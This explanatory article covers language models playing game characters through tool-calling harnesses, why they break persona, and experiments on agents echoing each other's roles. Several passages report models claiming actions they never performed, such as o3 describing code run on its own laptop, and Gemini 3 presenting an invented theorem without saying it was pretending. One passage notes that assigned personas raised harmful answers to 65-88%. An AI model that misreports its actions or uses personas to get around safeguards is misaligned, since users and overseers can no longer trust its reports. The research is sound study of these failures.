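# Language models as characters in multi-agent games: role-play, consistency, and the gap between what agents say and what they do

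## How a language model plays a character through a game interface

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Since about 2019, researchers and game studios have used these models to play characters in games, such as a shopkeeper who haggles, a rival in a negotiation or the game master of a tabletop adventure. In many recent designs, the model writes the character's lines and also controls its body by outputting calls to functions such as move or attack, which the game program runs. Language models may also play the other characters in the scene.

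The model has to speak and behave as its persona, the character its instructions describe, with that character's traits, knowledge and aims, while also operating the interface correctly. Sometimes it drops the character and talks about the game, its instructions or its own nature as an AI. At other times, the character says one thing while the model's function calls do something else or nothing.

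*Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) sorts the games that suit a language model into three groups: board games such as chess, whose moves can be written as short strings of symbols; games already played in ordinary language, such as the text adventure *Zork*; and games that let an outside program control a character through a programming interface. The paper also points out that a non-player character, unlike a player, never aims to win. This affects how to judge such a character, because a guard who gives way to a well-told story may work better as fiction than one nobody can get past.

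### From predicting text to playing a part

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. When the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the passage, it had David write a lukewarm reference. Writing that continuation requires some representation of what each character wants and knows, so Marks and colleagues compare a pre-trained model to an author who can write many characters.

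In post-training, the developer feeds the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts its parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues view the Assistant as a character that the model has practised far more than any other, though they say they are unsure how complete this view is. On this view, asking the post-trained model to play a gate guard means asking it to set the Assistant character aside.

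The developer assigns the character in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation. A guard's system prompt might read: "You are the guard of the north gate. You are loyal to the captain and short-tempered. After dusk, admit only people who carry the captain's pass." In some systems, the prompt also gives the model another identity. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the Harmony format for the gpt-oss models, tells developers to keep a top-ranking message which states that the model is ChatGPT, and to put any new identity, such as the guard's, in a second message one rank lower.

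Good role-play can conflict with good assistance. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing with language models, gives the example of a model playing the user's enemy, which plays the part worse the more helpful it is. The guard is a milder case, since the persona requires rudely refusing somebody who wants to come in at the gate.

### The loop, the harness and the game state

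A language model produces only text, so it needs an interface to move a guard around. The developer gives the model a list of functions, with a description of each function and its arguments. The guard has four: say (a listener and a line), move (a place), open_gate (no arguments) and attack (a target). To use one, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, with the function's name and arguments. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model never runs the function itself; another program reads the request, runs the operation and sends back the result.

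That other program is the harness. It supplies the prompts, keeps the history, passes the model's calls to the game and returns the game's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for OpenAI's coding agent, and a game agent uses the same one. The harness assembles a prompt and queries the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call. A model that receives observations and makes calls in such a loop is an agent.

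The game program keeps its own record, called the game state, of where everyone stands, what they carry and whether the gate is open. This record stays true whatever a character says. Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024), in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, built a game master this way, using GPT-4 to run a tabletop adventure. GPT-4 could call functions that rolled dice and others that changed the state directly, for instance by adding an item to a player's inventory. To see whether the functions helped, they wrote 30 short tests, each with a starting state, a stretch of dialogue and the correct state afterwards. GPT-4 got 46% of them right when it had only the state-changing functions and 27% when it had to update the state without functions.

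All the agent's information about the scene has to fit into its prompt. Bolin notes that each new turn includes the whole earlier conversation, with its tool calls, until the prompt approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. A game character loses anything this version omits, unless the harness has stored it elsewhere.

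Some harnesses do. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LARP*, designed one for open-world games with a long-term store of memories, from which the harness retrieves a few for the current scene. Each memory carries a score

σ = αλN(1 + βt)^(−ψ)

where λ is the memory's importance, N the number of times the harness has retrieved it, t the time since the last retrieval and ψ a rate of forgetting set separately for each character; α and β are scaling constants. Yan and colleagues describe σ as marking the probability of forgetting, but it falls with time and rises with importance, so it behaves more like the strength of the memory. Actions get similar treatment. The harness looks for a stored routine that fits the task, and if none exists, a model writes new code out of the basic functions. The harness runs and checks that code, and saves it for reuse if it works.

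A character's bad performance may come from the harness rather than the model. For example, a guard may forget the captain's order because the harness failed to retrieve it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together.

### What one turn produces

Here is the guard on an ordinary evening, as the harness might log it:

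```
OBSERVATION  Dusk. The north gate is shut. A merchant outside holds up
             a pass with the captain's seal and says: "Open up, it's freezing."
REASONING    That is the captain's seal, so the order allows this one in.
             I don't have to be pleasant about it.
SPEECH       say("merchant", "Freezing? Try standing here all day. Get in.")
CALL         open_gate()
RESULT       ok: the north gate is open
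```

The model produced the reasoning, the speech and the call. The reasoning is private: it stays in the log, and no other character receives it. The speech reaches the merchant. Only the call changes the game state. Delete the reasoning and the spoken line, and the gate still opens; delete the call, and it stays shut no matter what the guard said. (In this game "say" is technically a function too, but all it does is deliver words, so its output counts here as speech. "Call" means move, open_gate or attack.)

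OpenAI describes a similar separation in its gpt-oss models, which write into three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "final" for messages to the user and "commentary" for most function calls. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing the reasoning to users, partly because it may reveal the instructions behind the system. It also tells developers to drop old reasoning from the prompt once a final message has ended the turn, though the function calls can stay. In a game, a model playing a guard might reason "I'll send this one to the wrong gate" and then give false directions. On the next turn, its history will include the directions but not the plan behind them, unless the harness keeps notes.

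Text-game research separated speaking from acting before tool calling existed. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced LIGHT, a text adventure with 663 locations and 1,755 characters, each with a short written persona. It also collected about 11,000 episodes in which pairs of people played those characters. On each turn, a player could produce one line of dialogue and one action or emote. An action such as "put robes in closet" changed the game state in a defined way and ran only if its conditions were met. An emote, such as a wink, only notified nearby characters. The models learned to choose lines and actions from lists of candidates. In locations familiar from training, the best model matched the human player's action 51% of the time, compared with 62% for people given the same task.

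### Five failures and a lie

Small changes to the guard's turn give five different failures, and one case that only looks like a failure.

| Case | The guard says | Call and result | Game state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act narrated, never called | "Fine." *Hauls the gate open.* "In you go." | none | gate shut |
| Call contradicts the line | "Nobody gets in tonight." | open_gate() succeeds | gate open |
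| Success narrated after a failed call | "It's open. Move." | open_gate() fails: winch jammed | gate shut |
| Valid call, wrong for the character | "Defend yourself, Captain!" | attack("captain") succeeds | captain wounded |
| Meta-commentary | "As an AI, I can call open_gate if you'd like." | none | gate shut |
| Deliberate lie (no failure) | "Wait there. I have to find the key." | move("captain's tower") succeeds | guard with the captain, merchant outside |

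A model can narrate an action without making the call that performs it, and this is easy to miss because the transcript still reads well. In a similar example from Anthropic, a booking agent can tell a customer that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Marks and colleagues cite two cases from outside games: a Claude model running a vending business that promised to deliver to a customer in person, and reports of OpenAI's o3 describing code it said it had run on its own laptop. GPT-4 made a related mistake as the game master in Song and colleagues' work. It sometimes treated a dice roll as settling the matter and never made the further call that would have recorded the result.

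A character that narrates an act without calling a function is not always making an error, though. In a sample dialogue from LIGHT that Urbanek and colleagues print, a king orders a servant to polish the royal scepter. The servant promises to do it at once, puts the scepter in a bucket, and later reports that it is almost ready. The servant was played by a human, who could only talk about polishing because it is not among the actions the paper lists for the game. The guard's failure to open the gate was an error because open_gate was available. Judging narrated acts fairly therefore requires first checking which functions the game offers.

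A function call that contradicts the character's spoken line is worse for the other players, who hear the guard refuse and then see the gate open. It also leaves an observer unsure whether the line or the call was the mistake. The guard may have meant to refuse and called the wrong function, or meant to admit the merchant and spoken out of irritation.

When a function call fails, the harness normally reports the failure to the model. In *Labyrinth*, one player tries to drink a "Super Speed potion" while carrying only a "Super Strength potion", and the function returns a failure. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows how an ordinary assistant responds to a failed call. The harness marks the result as an error, and the model apologises and explains that the weather service is unavailable. If a model playing a guard said "The open_gate function returned an error", it would be honest but would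 break character. Even a model that has learned to report errors plainly still has to put the failure in the guard's own terms, with something like "Winch is stuck. You'll wait."

The attack on the captain is a different problem, because the guard's words match its actions and the game accepts the command. Validity checks test whether an action is physically possible. In *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020), which added quests to LIGHT, the game engine lists the valid actions at each step, and giving away a sword is valid only for a character who has one. The engine does not check whether a loyal guard would strike the captain. When collecting games from human players, Ammanabrolu and colleagues added a check on role-play. A trained model scored each player's lines, and players could act only after their scores had reached a threshold. But the scores covered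 only what players said, so a player who spoke like a loyal guard would have passed even if they then attacked the captain. The same failure is probably harder to spot when the action is less dramatic, such as when the guard opens the gate to a stranger without a pass because the stranger asked nicely.

Meta-commentary is the easiest of the five to spot, usually from the wording alone. The next section discusses why models produce it, but the harness can cause it too. OpenAI notes that gpt-oss sometimes writes a short "preamble", meant for the user, about the functions it is about to call. This is useful in a coding tool, but if a game harness sends the preamble to the other characters as speech, the merchant will hear the guard describe its function calls.

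A character may also lie on purpose. Suppose the guard notices that the seal is forged, tells the merchant to wait while it looks for the key, and goes to warn the captain. Its words and its call diverge as much as in any of the failures, but a loyal guard should act this way. The persona supplies a reason for the divergence, and the guard's later behaviour fits that reason, since it reports to the captain and does not come back with a key. Even "It's open. Move." could be a trap instead of a mistake. These failures are therefore hard to count, because a check that only compares speech with calls would also penalise good acting.

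### When the other characters are agents too

If a language model also plays the merchant, each character's words become part of the other's prompt, so an act that one agent only narrated can spread to the other. For example, the guard's agent may write that the guard "hauls the gate open" without making the call to open it. If the merchant's agent then calls move, it may receive an error that corrects the story. Or it may narrate walking through, and the two characters then talk as if they were in the courtyard, though neither has entered it. Each new line adds to a history in which the gate is open.

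The interface also lets characters change the world legitimately by persuading others to act. In the quests of Ammanabrolu and colleagues, a character who wants a sword can pick one up or talk its partner into handing one over, but the partner still has to perform the action. Similarly, a merchant who talks the guard into opening the gate has done nothing wrong, and if the guard gave in too easily, that weakness is visible in the guard's call.

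Each agent normally has its own prompt and its own view of the scene. The merchant does not know the captain's order and cannot read the guard's reasoning, which makes bluffing possible. But the merchant, like anyone else who sees only the conversation, cannot tell a bluff from a mistake.

There may be no person to notice that a scene has gone wrong. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 play both the game master and the players through 24 scenes, and the game easily got stuck in a loop with everybody waiting for a dice roll. A human player would presumably have rolled the dice or complained. Giving the game master a function for rolling dice helped. Seven human raters scored the game master's consistency at 3.4 on average when it had the game state but no functions, 4.0 with the dice function, and 4.4 when it could also change the state.

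## Why models step out of character: the proposed explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for persona breaks. A single out-of-character line from the gate guard could have two or three causes, and different causes need different repairs. If the chat format makes it unclear who is speaking, for example, relabelling the transcript should help and retraining would waste money. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary chat, so applying it to games takes some guesswork.

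### The Assistant underneath the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggested in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* treating everything a chatbot says as role-play. The model reads a description of a character and some dialogue, then continues as that character plausibly would. The description is usually short, and the conversation makes up more of the model's input as it grows. The conversation can also extend or overwrite the description, so a user can lead the model into a different role without meaning to.

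They also argue that the model never settles on one character. They illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. The chatbot doesn't commit to an object at the start, as a person would. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object.

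Shanahan and colleagues also think of a character as a range of candidates that each new line narrows. The guard's prompt fits a surly soldier, a hobbyist typing a surly soldier's lines on a forum, and an AI system imitating such a soldier. All three would write much the same words while turning merchants away, but they would answer differently if somebody asked about the rules of the game.

On this view, a model that drops its character has taken up another one. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about models with only pre-training, deny that such models have any "true authentic voice" underneath. After post-training, the character a model takes up is by far the most likely to be the Assistant.

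nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argued that developers never properly defined this favoured character. As Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarise the argument, the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with whatever patterns its training offers. If so, a return to the Assistant could look different each time: an offer of help in one scene, science-fiction musings about being a machine in another.

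One commenter on the essay *the void* objected that post-training applies so much pressure that it overrides anything the model learned about AI characters beforehand. Another proposed a test in which a base model would be trained to imitate one well-documented real person, and expected it to show fewer inconsistencies than an ordinary assistant. nostalgebraist had once built a bot from posts on a personal blog, but considered it a poor version of this experiment, partly because the early versions ran on very weak models.

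Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which the Assistant's preferences seem to affect what the model writes for another speaker, though that speaker is a user rather than an assigned persona like the guard. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a pleasant mathematics problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pre-trained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

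#### Finding the Assistant in the model's activity

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The team drew up 275 roles, from lawyer and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which made 1,200 answers per role. Another language model removed the answers that failed to play the role. The team then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers, so that a single point represented each role. They also averaged the activations from answers the models gave as themselves.

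Next, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary answers lay almost at the professional end. For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the direction more simply:

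v = ā(Assistant) − ā(roles)

Here ā(Assistant) is the average activation over the ordinary answers, and ā(roles) is the average over the fully played roles. They call v the Assistant Axis.

To find out whether the axis affects behaviour, they added multiples of v to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. They chose 50 roles that the models tended to play half-heartedly. Told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushed further still, it gave its name as C-17 and talked of praying to the god of the code. (At the extreme, Llama and Gemma also turned to mystical, poetic prose.)

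Qwen normally breaks persona when asked directly about its identity, but steering the model along one direction removed the break. This is probably the best evidence that the pull of the Assistant persona can cause breaks, although the test used only direct questions, with no story under way.

The axis also exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues steered two pre-trained models towards the Assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering made the completions more likely to describe therapists, consultants and other helpful people, so post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely out of human characters already present in the pre-trained models.

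Lu and colleagues then followed the three chat models through conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was distressed or pressed them about their inner experience. These models were not playing characters, so the experiment did not test whether the activations of a model playing a game character move back towards the Assistant before it breaks character.

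It also suggests that meta-commentary may have more than one source. A guard that offers to call open_gate "if you'd like" sounds like the Assistant, but one that starts wondering what it is like to be a program may be moving away from the Assistant.

To hold a model near the Assistant, they used a rule called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis it lies, and τ is a floor. If the activation is below the floor, the rule adds enough of v to bring it back up; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, none of which tested acting. A game would need a ceiling instead, to keep the guard from turning into the Assistant. Lu and colleagues note that replacing "min" with "max"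 produces a ceiling, but their experiments used the floor.

The Assistant explanation would be doubtful if models without post-training offered help or mentioned being an AI mid-scene as often as models with it. The comparison would need an old base model, since newer ones were trained on many chatbot conversations. Judging by the axis, a clerk or an adviser should also break character more often than a ghost, because those roles lie closer to the Assistant.

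### The persona prompt loses influence

To choose each token, a model assigns weights to the earlier tokens in its context, a step called attention. The weights add up to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the others. If the weights were equal, a persona prompt of m tokens in a context of n tokens would get a share of m/n. A 300-token prompt would get 30% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 30,000. Real models weight tokens very unevenly, but the persona prompt still shares a fixed total with the rest of the context.

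Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models follow their instructions less as a conversation goes on because the system prompt receives a shrinking share of attention, an effect known as attention decay. They had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. To counter it, they proposed split-softmax, a method that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention however long the conversation gets.

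Later work also links drift to conversation length. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) review studies in which models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations grew, and in which models eventually returned to their default ways of responding. They also cite a 2026 argument that attention lacks an equivalent of executive control, which would strengthen task-relevant information as distractions accumulate. Their own experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 28-turn conversations. Repeating the whole persona prompt reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

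Attention decay does not explain some findings well. Leins and colleagues report that models can still describe their persona correctly when asked directly, even while their spontaneous behaviour moves away from it. The prompt is evidently still available to them. Attention decay could still be the cause if a direct question draws attention back to the prompt, which seems plausible, but the decay would then be easy to reverse.

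Lu and colleagues also found that a user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but poorly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model's position seemed to depend mainly on what the user had just said, which does not fit a slow fade.

Long conversations differ from short ones in content as well as length, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. Shanahan and colleagues would also expect more breaks in a long conversation, because it contains more text that can overwrite the character. An experimenter could separate the explanations by padding the guard's history to the same length either with good in-character scenes or with chat about the rules. Attention decay predicts breaks in both cases, so if the guard stayed in character after 20,000 tokens of well-played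 scenes, attention decay alone could not be the cause.

### The transcript confuses who said what

In post-training dialogues, every message carries a label, usually "user" or "assistant", and the model writes the ones labelled "assistant". When two models talk to each other, the harness has to assign a label to each line. If it sends both models the same labelled transcript, one model's own lines will have the other party's label.

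| Speaker of the line | Label in a shared transcript | What the guard's model should see | What the merchant's model should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | user | partner | self |
| Guard | assistant | self | partner |

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), which describes a system for generating conversations between models, offers three hypotheses about why agents drift or start echoing their partners. One is role-label ambiguity, in which a line's content shows that the partner spoke it but its label marks it as the model's own. The model may then continue in the wrong role.

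Their alignment hypothesis resembles the Assistant explanation. Post-training rewards giving advice and being supportive, and rarely gives a model practice at playing a customer who needs help and pushes back. A model in that role therefore tends to "snap back" into helping, especially after reading many helpful lines from its partner.

Their feedback hypothesis is that two agents can draw each other out of character. Models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so if one agent slips, the other may do the same, which makes further slips more likely.

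In one published example, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asks an adviser how to simplify it. The adviser suggests starting with the basics. The client then asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later, the client assures the adviser of its support.

Their fix stores each line with its speaker's name and relabels the history for each agent, as in the last two columns of the table, without changing the wording or order. Human annotators then found no echoing, though some persona drift remained. This is strong evidence that how a harness presents the history matters, but weaker evidence for role-label ambiguity in particular, because Luo and Laban think clear labels also weaken the feedback and remove some of the cues that call up the Assistant.

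The client who turns adviser is also ambiguous because its partner was playing an adviser, so copying the partner and reverting to the Assistant would look nearly the same. Pairing the model with a rude character would distinguish the two explanations. If a timid merchant becomes abusive while talking to an abusive guard, it is echoing the guard, but if it starts offering the guard helpful suggestions, reversion to the Assistant is the likelier cause. A scripted partner who never slips would test the feedback hypothesis, which predicts that the model should then return to character after a single slip.

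Ko and Geiping provide some evidence that a model's partner affects how it behaves. They ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics among seven models, pairing each model with copies of itself and with other models. When paired with a copy of itself, each model tended toward its own characteristic style. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong influence, and its partners took on traits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An agent could therefore pick up the habit of commenting on the conversation from its partner. However, these models were debating assigned positions and had no fictional persona to maintain.

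### Human role-play includes talk about the game

People who play tabletop games switch between speaking as their characters and discussing the rules, sometimes within moments. A model trained on records of such games learns to do both.

Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, collected nearly 900 games, about 58 million words, from a forum where people play by posting their turns. They trained a classifier on posts from another forum, which keeps in-character and out-of-character talk on separate boards, and used it to label every paragraph from the first forum. In one of their examples, the in-character post has Kuros draw his bow, steady his breath and shoot at a bandit, and the matching out-of-character post gives the dice roll and the damage.

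They then trained versions of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, to write the next turn of a game. Some versions received labels stating which character was acting, whether a fight was under way, and whether the turn was in or out of character. Six professional raters scored the results. For the version with labels on the current turn only, in-character turns scored 0.93 points higher for interest than out-of-character turns on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.4 for the version trained without labels and 1.02 for turns written by the human players. By this measure, the model with a label separated the two kinds of talk about as sharply as people did.

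In the printed samples, the version without labels showed this mixing when it cast a spell and then added a bracketed question about whether the rules allowed it. Labels did not always keep game mechanics out of the role-play. Asked to play an elf wizard, a labelled version taunted some goblins, cast its spell and finished with "Attack: 22 Damage: 6", numbers it had made up without rolling dice.

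This explanation fits breaks in which the model sounds like a player, but not "As an AI, I can call open_gate", which a forum player would hardly write. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained LaMDA on game records, so their results are weak evidence of how much such records influence a general-purpose model today. If the explanation is right, breaks should occur mostly around dice, rules and turn order, and an explicit in-character label should reduce them. If nearly all breaks sound like a helpful assistant, forum play is probably not the source.

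### Function descriptions and error messages

A game agent's prompt contains text that resembles software documentation, such as a list of functions with their argument types, or a result like "error: precondition failed". A guard in a story would never read such text. A model that continues text in the same style might respond as a programmer's assistant would, and keep that tone in the guard's next line of speech.

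Two findings make this plausible. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model treated it as a line in a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata instead of writing a poem. Formatting alone can evidently change the kind of document a model continues. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, technical questions and requests for bounded tasks kept models close to the Assistant.

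Neither experiment involved tool calls, and there seems to be no direct test of the idea. A small experiment could give the same guard the same four functions, described once in technical language and once in the language of the gatehouse. When the winch jams, the function would return an error code in half the runs and "the winch will not turn" in the others. If the explanation is right, breaks in character should cluster just after technical messages. If they are as common after the plainly worded failure, the wording is not the cause, and post-training that teaches models to report errors openly could be.

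### Breaks that developers want

Developers also deliberately train models to leave a role. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to an actor who can play many parts while keeping the same underlying values. Under the constitution's honesty rules, role-play that a user has set up does not count as lying, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even when a company has given it another persona. OpenAI's Model Spec also treats honesty as a default that a user can set aside by explicitly asking for role-play.

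Lu and colleagues' results show why a developer might want such limits. Their three models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly. When a prompt first assigned a persona likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. The choice of role also mattered, since a demon persona gave more harmful answers than an angel persona even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

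These rules can be hard to apply in a game because a model may receive identical text in situations that call for different responses. If a human player sincerely asks the guard whether it is a machine, the guard's model should probably break character. But if the merchant's model produces the same question as a line in the scene, the guard's model should stay in character, because no one sincerely wants to know.

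Some users complain of the opposite failure, in which a model starts playing a part without telling them. One asked Gemini 3 to extend a theorem about matrices to a setting where it makes no sense. The model correctly explained that no direct equivalent existed. The user told it to come up with one anyway, and to invent its own measure of size if necessary. The model replied "Challenge accepted" and produced a nonsensical theorem, which it used to "prove" both a famous conjecture in computer science and its opposite. It never said that it was pretending. A reader objected that the user had more or less ordered it to pretend by rejecting the honest answer. Even so, a model that cannot tell when a person wants fiction is likely to stay in a role when it should leave, and also to leave when nobody wants it to.

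An intended break from character should have a cause in the scene, such as a sincere question or a risk of harm. When a guard announces that it is an AI while inspecting a merchant's goods, nothing in the scene explains the break, so it is probably unintended.

### How the predictions differ

The table shows what each explanation implies for a game. Many entries are inferred from the proposed mechanisms, and few have been tested with agents that speak and act.

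| Explanation | Longer conversation | Type of partner | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the Assistant | Matters less than what the last message asked for | More breaks when the partner wants help or advice | More breaks if calls resemble ordinary technical work |
| Fading persona prompt | Steady rise in breaks, whatever the content | No difference at equal length | More breaks when long results fill the context |
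| Confused speaker labels | More chances for confusion as mislabelled lines pile up | Trouble when two models share one labelled transcript | Little effect |
| Feedback between agents | Rise after the first slip | Large effect; a partner who never slips should stop the spread | Little direct effect |
| Talk about the game in training data | Depends on how often rules come up | More breaks with partners who write like forum players | More breaks around dice and rules |
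| Technical language | Depends on the number of calls, not turns | Little effect | Breaks cluster after calls, especially errors |
| Intended break | No effect by itself | More breaks when a person sincerely asks or seems at risk | Breaks when the role calls for a harmful action |

Counting breaks per turn would not separate these explanations, because a long game usually has more tokens, more tool calls and more chances for a partner to slip. For example, a guard with many functions should break character more often than one who only talks, whether the cause is a fading prompt or technical language. But long results in plain language should cause breaks only if the prompt is fading, and short error codes only if the technical language is the cause.

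## Experiments on whether agents keep their roles when they talk to each other

Several research groups have had language models talk to each other and checked whether each kept its assigned role. Most of the conversations were sales talks, debates or everyday chats, but one experiment used a survival game. The most detailed results on echoing come from the sales talks, where the agents, much like game characters, had private aims and functions to call.

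### Customers who start selling

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent in hotel booking, car sales and the purchase of industrial supplies. Each agent had its own objective, functions and scoring rule, and the two exchanged only messages. In the hotel task, the customer wanted a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. It scored one point for every dollar it saved and three points for an extra such as breakfast. The hotel scored ten points for a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit, so a deal could suit both sides. The customer had functions to evaluate and store offers, but only the hotel could call the function that made a booking.

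The Salesforce team tested 22 versions of the customer against three sellers, a total of 66 configurations, and collected more than 2,500 conversations. The customers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or 2025, some at several levels of reasoning effort. GPT-4o also served as the judge, identifying whether an agent in each conversation had slipped into the other's role and, if so, which agent it was and which message first showed the slip.

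In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a hotel customer, gave its name as John Smith and accepted a room at $140. GPT-5, playing the hotel, confirmed the booking. The customer then confirmed it too, called the hotel "Mr. Smith", and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another conversation, o3 was supposed to buy battery cells. When the seller could not find them in its catalogue, o3 offered to supply 100,000 at $3.20 each.

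Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the customer's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, between 64% and 73% in all three businesses, and GPT-5 had the lowest, between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply purchases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, echoed in 11.5% of conversations, less than many larger models. Reasoning before each reply helped only a little. Reasoning models echoed in about 33% of conversations at low, medium and high effort, compared with 37.7% for models that did not reason. Their reasoning logs rarely contained any check on the role, such as a note that a line sounded like a seller's.

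All these rates come from conversations that ended in a completed deal, which were 93.2% of the total. A developer who checked only whether the customer got a room would have counted all of these conversations as successes. Shekkizhar and colleagues write that echoing does not prevent agents from completing the task, but they did not look for echoing in the conversations that failed, so it may have caused some of those failures.

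Echoing does not always hurt the agent that does it, either. A car dealer offered a Toyota for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied as if it were the salesman, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, so the customer got a price $1,000 lower despite speaking in the wrong role.

Some of the echoing may come from agents misunderstanding who their partner was. According to its prompt, the customer was booking a room on behalf of a human, and in one reasoning log a Gemini customer refers to "the user" who wants a room and plans to report back to this user. It seems to have taken the hotel for its own client. A line such as "I've saved that offer for you", which Shekkizhar and colleagues count as hotel language, would make sense from an assistant reporting to a client. The customer was also promised a commission, which probably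 added to the confusion. This reading does not explain the welcome to the Business Center Hotel, so the published rates probably include both agents that copied their partner and agents that mistook it for their client.

#### Prompts, roles and timing

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three levels of instruction. They first told the agent only that it was a customer, then added that it should act like someone who needs a room and is looking for good value, and finally added that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of losing the customer role stayed between 64% and 73% under all three, and the OpenAI models responded unevenly. Better instructions helped somewhat but did not solve the problem in models already prone to it.

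Customers echoed more than sellers in every business. Like Luo and Laban, Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that models get too little training in playing a customer. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the customers ran on 22 versions of the models and the sellers on three. In a fourth setting, a consultation between a doctor and a patient, most models did not echo, though Llama 3.1 8B did 30% of the time. The team guesses that a clear difference in authority helps the agents stay in their roles.

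The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues take as a hint that the model's attention to its instructions decays. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the first echo typically came about two turns before the end. The closing of the deal could itself be the trigger, since a hotel clerk would be confirming things and thanking people at that point. Longer negotiations would help to test this. If attention decay is the cause, the first echo should still come around turn eight, well before the deal.

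To check GPT-4o's judgments, human reviewers read 150 conversations and agreed with it on 91.1% of them. But on a shared sample, the rate of echoing varied widely by judge, from 28% of conversations with GPT-4o to 41% with Claude Haiku and 46% with GPT-4.1. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate, at least until someone corrects the rates for the judge's errors.

### Making the agent state its role

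The most effective remedy in the study was a structured response, in which the model fills in named fields instead of writing free text. There were two fields: "role", a short description of who the agent is, and "message", its reply. The program read both and passed only the message to the other agent. For the gate guard, the output might look like this:

```
role:     "Guard of the north gate, under the captain's orders"
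message:  "Show me the pass. Closer. I can't read it from there."
```

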